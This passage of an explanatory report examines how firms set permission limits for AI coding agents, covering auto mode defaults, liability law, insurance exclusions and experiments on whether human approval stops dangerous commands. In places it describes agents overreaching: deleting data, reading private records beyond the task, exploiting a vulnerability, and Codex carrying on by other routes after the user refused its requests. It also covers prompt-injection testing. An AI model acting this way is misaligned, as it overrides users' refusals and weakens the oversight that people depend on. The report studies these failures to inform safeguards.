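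Enterprise customers were therefore behind for 45 days, although Anthropic let administrators make auto mode their firm's default sooner through managed settings. The gap in Claude Code has since closed. Anthropic's October 22 promise to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed came in a notice about most of its other apps, including Cowork, where a difference remains. According to Anthropic's help page, new Cowork tasks start in a mode called "Automatically approve" on individual and Team plans, but on Enterprise plans this mode is off unless an administrator turns it on.

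Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, remain an exception in Claude Code because their sessions still start in Manual mode. Auto mode and bypass mode are also available to them, so the difference is in the starting mode.

During those 45 days, Enterprise developers had less autonomy than everyone else only if they left the settings alone. Many Claude Code users have their own broad allow rules. In Manual mode, a rule that allows Python lets the agent run any Python script without prompting the developer or having a model review it. Auto mode suspends such rules and has a model review the script. A developer with that rule who moved from Manual to auto mode would therefore have had fewer prompts but tighter limits.

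The default also matters less to a firm than to an individual because an administrator's choice overrides it. A firm that set Manual mode in its managed settings in July still had it in October. The staged change gave administrators time to make that choice. Anthropic has not published how many did.

### Firms that moved first

Some companies adopted auto mode before Anthropic made it the default for anyone. Anthropic's announcement mentions four of them (Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health), and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the last three in more detail. Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic, which picked satisfied customers, so it is no guide to how most firms behave, but it is informative about why these firms loosened their limits and which limits they kept.

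Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to skip permissions entirely. Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer, began building an alternative that sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

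Zhou's team now runs research agents overnight. The agents study errors in the driving software, propose changes, run experiments and keep whatever improves the score. One worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which are proposed code changes for colleagues to review. People check the result instead of each step. Adobe's engineers work in a similar way, receiving finished pull requests from agents that build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries.

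Gusto adopted auto mode to keep its engineers out of bypass mode. One of them, Chad Kunsman, liked the speed of bypass mode but worried about a bad prompt or a prompt injection, and found auto mode better than either bypass mode or permission prompts. Auto mode gives the agent more autonomy than a policy in which every engineer reads every permission prompt, but less than the bypass mode some engineers were moving towards, so the change partly tightened Gusto's limits.

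Garner Health connected Claude Code to its main business systems. Before auto mode, its platform team maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Evan Magnussen, who manages that team, says telemetry (automatic records of what agents do) gives the company the confidence to grant more freedom. Magnussen thinks it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without it.

All three companies in Vorwerck's article control some actions more tightly than others. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it, and Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Kunsman turns auto mode off for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. These engineers give an agent more freedom when a colleague will see the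 work before it takes effect than when a message or command takes effect at once. This fits a pattern in which firms restrict consequential actions more than unattended work.

Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. This was not an experiment, so developers who adopted the mode early may already have been more productive. A count of pull requests also does not measure how useful they were.

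### Why one scientific service still asks

PegasusAI Studio gives scientists AI agents that build and run large computations on shared research computers. It is a university project, not a firm, but it has a firm's problem of many users on systems that other people own. Its developers have also explained their caution in unusual detail. In Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, they define three levels of autonomy:

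- At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies.
- At "approve", the agent makes changes and runs commands itself, but the riskier ones need the user's confirmation.
- At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project and data folders without approval. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The agent works under the user's identity and has no privileges the user lacks.

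Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot because "Autonomy must follow evidence". An obvious candidate is resubmitting a computation after the agent has repaired it, but they first want evidence that the agent does this reliably without human correction. Studio therefore records each failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run succeeded, and then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

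They had not collected any of these answers for evaluation when they wrote the paper, and most of Studio's users were its own developers and collaborators. To be 95% confident that unattended resubmission goes wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 resubmissions in a row without an error, assuming errors are independent. A large company could reach that number in a day, but a small scientific service might need months.

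Studio applies the principle less strictly than it sounds. It already lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without confirmation, which amounts to autopilot. It allows these edits because they can do little harm, not because the agent has a proven record. In effect, an action may run without confirmation if its consequences stay within the user's own files, and anything with wider consequences must wait for evidence.

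In one case the approvals added little delay, though the user was there to respond. A job in a project to reconstruct the first images of a black hole had failed twice because some software packages it needed were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which succeeded less than an hour after the first failure.

### What waiting costs

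A simple formula gives the cost when the user is slower to answer. Suppose a run has *n* actions that take *t* minutes each. A share *q* of them needs approval, and each approval takes *w* minutes to arrive. If the agent does nothing else while it waits, the run takes

*nt* + *nqw* minutes.

An agent that takes 200 actions of 15 seconds each finishes in 50 minutes. If 10% of those actions need a person's approval and each approval takes five minutes, the 20 waits add 100 minutes and the run takes 150. That share is realistic, since Zhou's prototype at Nuro passed about 10% of its actions to a person. With these timings, the agent spends more time waiting than working if more than 5% of its actions need approval.

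A firm can reduce the total time by having the agent pause for input less often or by answering faster. If someone answers within 30 seconds, the same run takes 60 minutes, but that person has to stay near the screen throughout. Developers can also run several agents at once, as Zhou does with three or four sessions, so that one works while another waits. Each run still takes as long, but the developer spends less time waiting.

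At night nobody is there to answer, so the first request for approval can end the run. If every action has the same chance *q* of needing approval, independently of the others, the agent reaches its first stop after 1/*q* actions on average. At 15 seconds per action, that is 10 actions, or two and a half minutes, if *q* is 10%, and 250 actions, or about an hour, if *q* is 0.4%. The agent's chance of completing all 200 actions without a stop is practically zero at 10% and about 45% at 0.4%.

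The lower figure is plausible for auto mode. Gusto found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, about what a 0.4% block rate would produce if each session had 25 actions.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, though, because risky actions tend to cluster. An agent repairing a database migration may edit and test for an hour without needing approval, then need three approvals in a row when it reaches production. Its first stop comes later than the 1/*q* estimate, when most of the work is finished. But an agent that needs access to a restricted system before it can begin stops immediately. The formula for the total time does not assume independence, because it only counts the waits.

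Even at 0.4%, an overnight run like Nuro's would be unlikely to succeed if every block meant waiting for a person. At 15 seconds per action, a seven-hour run has 1,680 actions, and about seven would be blocked. Auto mode avoids the wait by treating a block as a refusal, after which the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At 0.4%, 20 blocks would take about 5,000 actions, or nearly 21 hours. Three in a row would be extremely rare if blocks were independent, but an agent that keeps trying variations of a forbidden command could reach three within a minute.

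Firms don't need auto mode to have an agent's actions refused instead of held for approval. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless the firm has arranged for something else to approve it. Since November 6, firms have had a setting that can make ordinary terminal sessions do the same, so the agent carries on with the rest of its task. With that setting, the company's migration agent could repair and test the script overnight and leave the change to production for someone to approve in the morning.

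## Liability, insurance and the cost of a mistake

Waiting for someone to approve the production change in the morning delays it by several hours. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agent could do and who would pay for it. If the harm falls on other people, a firm with ample money can expect to pay for all of it, but a private person cannot lose more than they own. The same agent, with the same chance of the same accident, then exposes the firm to a much larger loss than it would a private person, so the firm has reason to give the agent less autonomy.

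### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) calls people judgment proof if they cannot pay a court's award in full. Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly, for people who can pay nothing. He reasons that someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

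In Shavell's model, a person or firm chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x* and lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Someone with assets *y* who is neutral towards risk therefore minimises

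*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *L*).

The two formulas agree if a person's assets cover the loss. If the assets fall short, care is worth less to that person than to society, so the person takes too little. Shavell proves that people with assets below a certain level take no care, and that above this level care rises with assets.

Suppose a large firm and a freelance developer each use an agent on other people's customer records, and a serious leak would do $10 million of harm. The chance of such a leak is 1% a year, or 0.2% if a second person approves every action that touches the records. These approvals cost $50,000 a year in wages and delay. The firm could pay for all of the harm, but the freelancer has only $100,000.

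| | Solvent firm | Freelancer with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without approvals | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected liability with approvals | $20,000 | $200 |
| Saving from approvals | $80,000 | $800 |
| Pays $50,000 for approvals? | Yes | No |
| Smallest benefit that makes using the agent worthwhile | $70,000 | $1,000 |

The firm's cheapest way to use the agent costs $70,000 a year, with $50,000 going to approvals and $20,000 to remaining expected liability. If the agent's work on these records is worth $30,000 a year, the firm should forbid it, but the freelancer will go ahead without approvals. Shavell also distinguishes between people taking too little care because they can't pay for the harm they might do and their taking up risky activities they should avoid for the same reason.

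The firm's level of caution here is best for everyone affected, while the freelancer leaves the people in the database to bear $99,000 of a $100,000 expected loss. A gap between firms and power users can therefore mean that power users allow too much, and it doesn't by itself show that firms are wasting their agents' abilities.

The example also shows that limits should differ in the expensive safeguards, especially those that need another person's time. The freelancer would still accept any safeguard that saves $800 and costs less than that, such as an hour spent giving the agent a password that opens only the test database.

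The result depends partly on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they failed to take proper care, so taking proper care removes their liability entirely instead of making it less likely. Shavell shows that this gives them a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would count the approvals as proper care, they save the firm $100,000, compared with $80,000 under strict liability. Anyone with more than $5 million would then pay for the approvals, while under strict liability the threshold is $6.25 million. The freelancer has far less than either amount.

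### Testing the premises

The argument applies only to harm done to others. People bear their own losses in full, so a hobbyist whose agent could delete the hobbyist's own work already has good reason to take care. In many accidents caused by agents, at least part of the loss falls on the agent's user. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* treats the deletion at PocketOS as a loss to the company, which was using the agent and whose most recent surviving copy was three months old. For such losses, Shavell's model predicts that firms and individuals with the same amount at stake will take the same care. If a firm is stricter about its own database than an individual is, the likelier reason is that the firm's database is worth more.

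Firms can be judgment proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they have invested, and a company can put a risky activity into a subsidiary that owns very little. In the example above, requiring approvals would save a start-up with $1 million only $8,000, which is less than they cost, so it would refuse to pay for them, just like the freelancer. In the model, only those with more than about $6 million would pay for approvals, which excludes many firms and includes a few wealthy hobbyists.

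An engineer at a large firm may own no more than the freelancer does, and would have the same weak reason to protect strangers if the firm weren't liable. But the law generally makes employers pay for harm that employees do at work. Shavell lists this among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, because it puts the liability on someone who has assets and can control the person causing the risk. It also gives the firm a good reason to use managed settings, since without them it would have to pay for accidents that happen in a mode the engineer chose.

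The model also treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but the decision is made by a manager, whose interests can differ from the firm's. Suppose that bypass mode would earn a firm $300,000 a year in faster work and add $100,000 to its expected losses. The firm should allow it, but a security manager who gets no credit for the faster work and would probably lose their job after a leak will say no. If this is common, firms are stricter than they should be, even counting only their own gains and losses.

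Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, describes an arrangement that would produce this result. He told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for what it does, but that security becomes the owner by default "when nobody else is named". The security team then takes the blame for the agent's mistakes without sharing in its benefits. There is also pressure in the other direction. Managers can win praise for adopting AI quickly, and most firms in the Illumio survey admitted to deploying AI tools before the safeguards were ready. Nobody has measured which pressure has the stronger effect on agent settings.

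### Who must pay under the law

Liability can influence a firm's settings only if the law makes the firm liable. The rules differ considerably in whom they reach.

| Rule | Firms that use agents | Firms that sell agents | Private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Yes, for what they tell customers | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if they build the agent or substantially modify it | Yes | Not liable for ordinary use, and can claim compensation |
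| Named-person accountability in UK and Australian finance | Regulated financial firms | No | No |

An early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page saying that the airline does not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

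The Air Canada ruling states clearly that a firm is responsible for its software, but it carries limited weight. It is a small-claims decision, and Air Canada did not file the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The chatbot also only supplied information, so it was not an agent. The tribunal found Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, a duty that arose from its commercial relationship with a customer. The ruling does not settle what reasonable care would mean for an agent that issues refunds or edits bookings.

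California has since turned the same principle into a statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented it mainly as a response to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the statute's wording is broad enough to cover a coding agent.

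AB 316 removes one defence but adds no new duty. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and the person suing still needs a legal ground for the claim. The usual ground, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, is that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause to others through a lack of ordinary care. This applies to hobbyists as well as banks. If a hobbyist's agent wipes a stranger's server, the hobbyist can't argue in defence that the agent acted autonomously, but may have little money to pay damages.

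This is a negligence rule, so much depends on what counts as ordinary care. AB 316 leaves open whether a developer who runs an agent in bypass mode with production credentials has failed to take it. A firm with written limits, logs and an approval rule would at least have evidence to show a court. That gives firms a reason to adopt limits that leave a record, though these may not be the limits that best prevent harm.

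The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Contract terms cannot limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person.

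The directive mainly applies to companies that sell agents. A firm that only uses another company's agent is not liable under it, but a firm that develops an agent for its own business counts as a manufacturer. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent it bought in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that raises the risk. Turning on a bypass mode that the vendor provides probably would not count as such a modification, because the vendor foresaw it.

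Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. A family may therefore have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but a company whose production database is deleted has none under this directive. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

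The directive could therefore narrow the gap between firms and private users. It gives vendors a reason to set cautious defaults for consumers, whose losses they may have to pay for, and no comparable reason to protect business customers. A vendor could still argue that a consumer who ignored a warning and turned off every prompt was partly at fault, and such fault can reduce or eliminate compensation.

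Nandakumara told Zorz that courts and regulators hold an organisation responsible for any agent it switches on, and that "the vendor is never the answer". That is too strong, because AB 316 names developers alongside users and the EU directive holds manufacturers liable first.

His claim that financial regulators have gone furthest in assigning responsibility within firms is better supported. By his account, the UK's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for what a financial firm's AI does. He is a vendor executive, and his summary doesn't cover what the named person must do or what happens if they fail. Such rules apply to regulated firms that use agents, but not to vendors or private users. They could also worsen the problem of one-sided blame if the named person is the head of security, who has every reason to refuse permission.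 A named business leader would have to weigh the accident against the profit.

### What insurers exclude

Firms often pass liability on to an insurer, so the insurer's terms can matter as much as the law. In the United States, the standard policy against claims by other people is commercial general liability insurance. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes template wording for these policies. Insurers rely heavily on ISO's forms, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

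Since January 2026, ISO has offered three forms that exclude generative AI. The Big I, in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, describes them for its members, who are independent insurance agents:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
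- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code, a definition that clearly includes coding agents. The exclusion applies to harm arising out of generative AI, and the published descriptions mention no exception for output that a person has checked. A firm with such an exclusion therefore could not expect to regain its cover by adding permission prompts.

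Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, and it is unclear how many do. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Testudo sells cover for the risks that the forms exclude, so it would benefit from wide adoption. Half a year after the forms came out, most adoption still seemed to lie ahead. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk and did not know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, saw more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, and expected rapid adoption to follow. She added that an insurer with aggressive exclusions may lose customers.

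The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over any use of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued over a firm's careless rules for its agents, the insurer would not pay.

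These exclusions may have little effect on the settings of a coding agent, because the typical accident is a deleted database or an outage, which firms mostly insure against through cyber policies. Cyber insurers have been less drastic. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were mostly clarifying how their policy wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, still pays if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

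Most cyber policies are written to cover security events, such as break-ins, but an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm deliberately gave it. Claims Journal describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and there may be no unauthorised access at the outset. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers might not treat that decision as a cyber event, and the industry has discussed excluding liability for such decisions.

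Morgan Lewis argues in *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) that because an autonomous agent takes intermediate steps without further human approval, it may be unclear whether the firm authorised a step that causes a loss. Requiring approval for each step would make this clearer, but that may not help the firm. If a policy pays only for unauthorised actions, the loss may not be covered when an employee has approved the step that caused it.

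People in the insurance trade disagree about how far cover has shrunk. Erin Kenneally, whose start-up wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, argues in an interview that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini (2026)) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, who opposes broad exclusions and describes claims so far as "very limited". His colleague Nick Studer thinks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Both sides have a commercial interest, but if insurers have paid for few accidents with agents, as Doyle's remark suggests, they have little basis for charging a firm that gives its agents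 wide autonomy more than one that restricts them.

### Cover for agents, and its conditions

Shavell's model also shows that insurance can make people more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. In the earlier example, a fair premium for the firm's $10 million risk is $100,000 a year without approvals and $20,000 with them. If the insurer can see whether the firm requires approvals, it can offer the lower premium, and the firm saves $80,000 in premiums by spending $50,000 on approvals. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, so a fully insured firm saves nothing by requiring approvals and will drop them.

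Most private users will not buy this insurance. To insure the whole $10 million at a fair price, the freelancer would have to spend the entire $100,000 to remove an expected loss of $1,000. So if insurers start to demand limits on agents, those demands will affect firms but not most power users. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers making such cover compulsory. That tends to make people take more care if insurers can observe how careful they are, but it may also keep people with few assets out of activities they ought to be free to pursue.

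The new policies differ in how closely insurers examine the firms they cover. According to the Big I, Testudo planned to cover firms that use other companies' generative AI, including for third parties' financial losses from AI errors, and promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the cover easier to buy, but an insurer that doesn't check agents' permissions cannot reward a firm for restricting them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, another start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would then set some of the agents' limits itself.

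The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) bases its insurance policies on a certificate called AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced it was the first company with such a policy. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios that imitated real failures such as prompt injection. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said the certificate requires guardrails against such incidents. In an earlier interview with Fortune (2025), Kvist said insurers can often make customers take certain steps before they qualify for cover.

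The safeguards that ElevenLabs describes are mostly automatic. They include tests before launch, monitoring of all calls and moderation software that can end an unsafe conversation. A person does not approve each sentence, which would be impossible in a telephone call. One ElevenLabs customer obtained the certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers property questions around the clock. Insurance of this kind may increase autonomy, since firms can now let an agent talk to customers unattended when they would not have risked it without cover.

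It is unclear how strict the certificate is. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, and that the company seeking certification picks its own auditor. An insurer that pays the claims has a good reason to test honestly. AIUC has less reason to do so if other insurers carry the risk, which Kvist's remark that "leading insurers" offer the cover suggests.

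IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* contains the clearest report of a condition about human approval. An interviewee named Leledakis had started to see insurers look for a person's involvement in AI-assisted messages to clients, limits on putting sensitive data into public language models, and better logging and auditing of AI output. These early signs concern messages and data more than commands, and none is a rule that a firm loses its cover if an engineer turns on bypass mode. Such rules may exist in private, since insurers rarely publish the questions they ask before they sell a policy.

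### Does liability change the settings?

Executives say that liability holds them back. Nuro, for example, refused to skip permissions partly for legal reasons. This is better evidence than a survey answer because the company acted on it, but its other reason was security, which might have been enough on its own. In the HfS survey, respondents named cybersecurity as a main barrier to scaling agents more than twice as often as legal and regulatory constraints.

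The timing doesn't suggest a strong effect either. AB 316 and the Verisk forms both arrived in January 2026, and in October most firms in the Illumio survey said they had given AI more freedom than a year earlier. They might have loosened their limits even faster without the threat of liability, and many of them may not be subject to Californian law or American policy forms. The EU directive came too late to explain what firms did in 2026, unless they were already preparing for it.

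Lawsuits give firms little specific reason to restrict what agents may do without asking permission. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. But according to McMullin, most of the litigation has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Requiring agents to ask permission before each shell command would have prevented few of those disputes.

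Because insurance policies renew on different dates, it is possible to test directly whether liability affects how firms limit their agents. Some firms will have received an AI exclusion in January and similar firms not until July, for reasons unrelated to their agents. With its customers' consent, an insurer or vendor could compare the two groups using Claude Code's records of permission modes. If liability matters, the firms that lost cover first should have restricted bypass mode first.

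## Does asking a person for approval prevent harm?

The firm with $10 million at risk paid for approvals because it assumed they would stop four out of five leaks. The approvals are worth their cost only if they stop at least half. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approvals stopped leaks at that rate, the firm would spend $50,000 to save an expected $13,600.

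Human approval, which cautious firms often treat as the safe setting, prevents harm only if the person reads the prompt, understands what the action would do, recognises the danger and refuses. Any of these steps can fail. If each succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the person stops only about 41% of dangerous actions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The agent also has to ask for approval. Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents and found that a setting's name did not reliably indicate whether the agent would ask. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. ChatGPT needed permission to open Gmail in its ordinary chat mode, but not in its agent mode, which works in a remote browser. Both products may have changed since,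 but a firm whose policy requires approval should check that its agents ask for it.

### Reading the prompt

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). These were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

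People are more careful with some prompts than with others. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% looked more closely at unexpected ones. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects, which is a small piece of direct evidence that people are stricter with agents at work than at home. Deadlines can make people less careful. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

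Reviewers also become less attentive as requests repeat, a problem known as approval fatigue. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, saw that the requests were all similar, and "stopped caring". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which presents an argument about design, describes this as a problem of allocating attention. It compares a hypothetical guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one, even though most people would call that guard safer.

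Usage data from Anthropic show that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This is weak evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, because it is hard to judge attention from an approval rate without knowing how many of the requests were dangerous. If only 3% of commands deserve to be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

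### Understanding the action

Approval prompts can mislead even careful readers, because they usually show a command without explaining its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Such reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented.

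Sometimes even a full description of an action doesn't tell the user enough to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user would have to remember or look up how the agent made the file to know that it contains the raw rows.

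The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
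| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Combining them into one statement may also have helped, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But with the best display, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend roughly 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt, and would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

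### Recognising danger and refusing

People may also understand an action and approve it anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, described in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

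Some of the overreach that participants approved was hardly dangerous. They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 participants allowed. Excluding that call, the same group approved about 32% of the overreach. But a third of the group let the agent read private messages or bank transactions that the task did not require. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, so people might be warier with their own accounts.

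Yan gave a second group a model that automatically approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Fewer prompts did not make people better at judging the remaining ones, although a session of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40%, mostly because its members approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. People who chose "never" did not see those prompts, so those who saw them may already have been more permissive.

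Every action in the private data category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without delaying any of the work. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If a firm knows an agent will never need the payroll system, denying access is better than requiring approval, because an approval rule leaves the decision to whoever is answering prompts that day.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but continued the task by other means, and the interviewee could not tell whether these respected the original refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and this is often what the user wants. But refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

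### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested all of these steps together. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and described the work to them as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

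The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

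Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure. Even early on, five out of six testers approved the command, so asking less often would not by itself have made them good reviewers. People also caught few of auto mode's mistakes, refusing six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

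The experiment has serious limits as a guide to work inside firms. The testers had no customers or colleagues to protect, and the code was not theirs. Someone looking at a command that would delete their own company's database would probably be more careful. The testers were also paid to get through a session, which may have encouraged them to keep clicking. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. If it also chose the commands, they may have matched the kinds of danger it had built auto mode to block.

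This experiment is more realistic than the other two in one respect, though, because Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request per session, and such requests are rare in real work.

| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Share that people did refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

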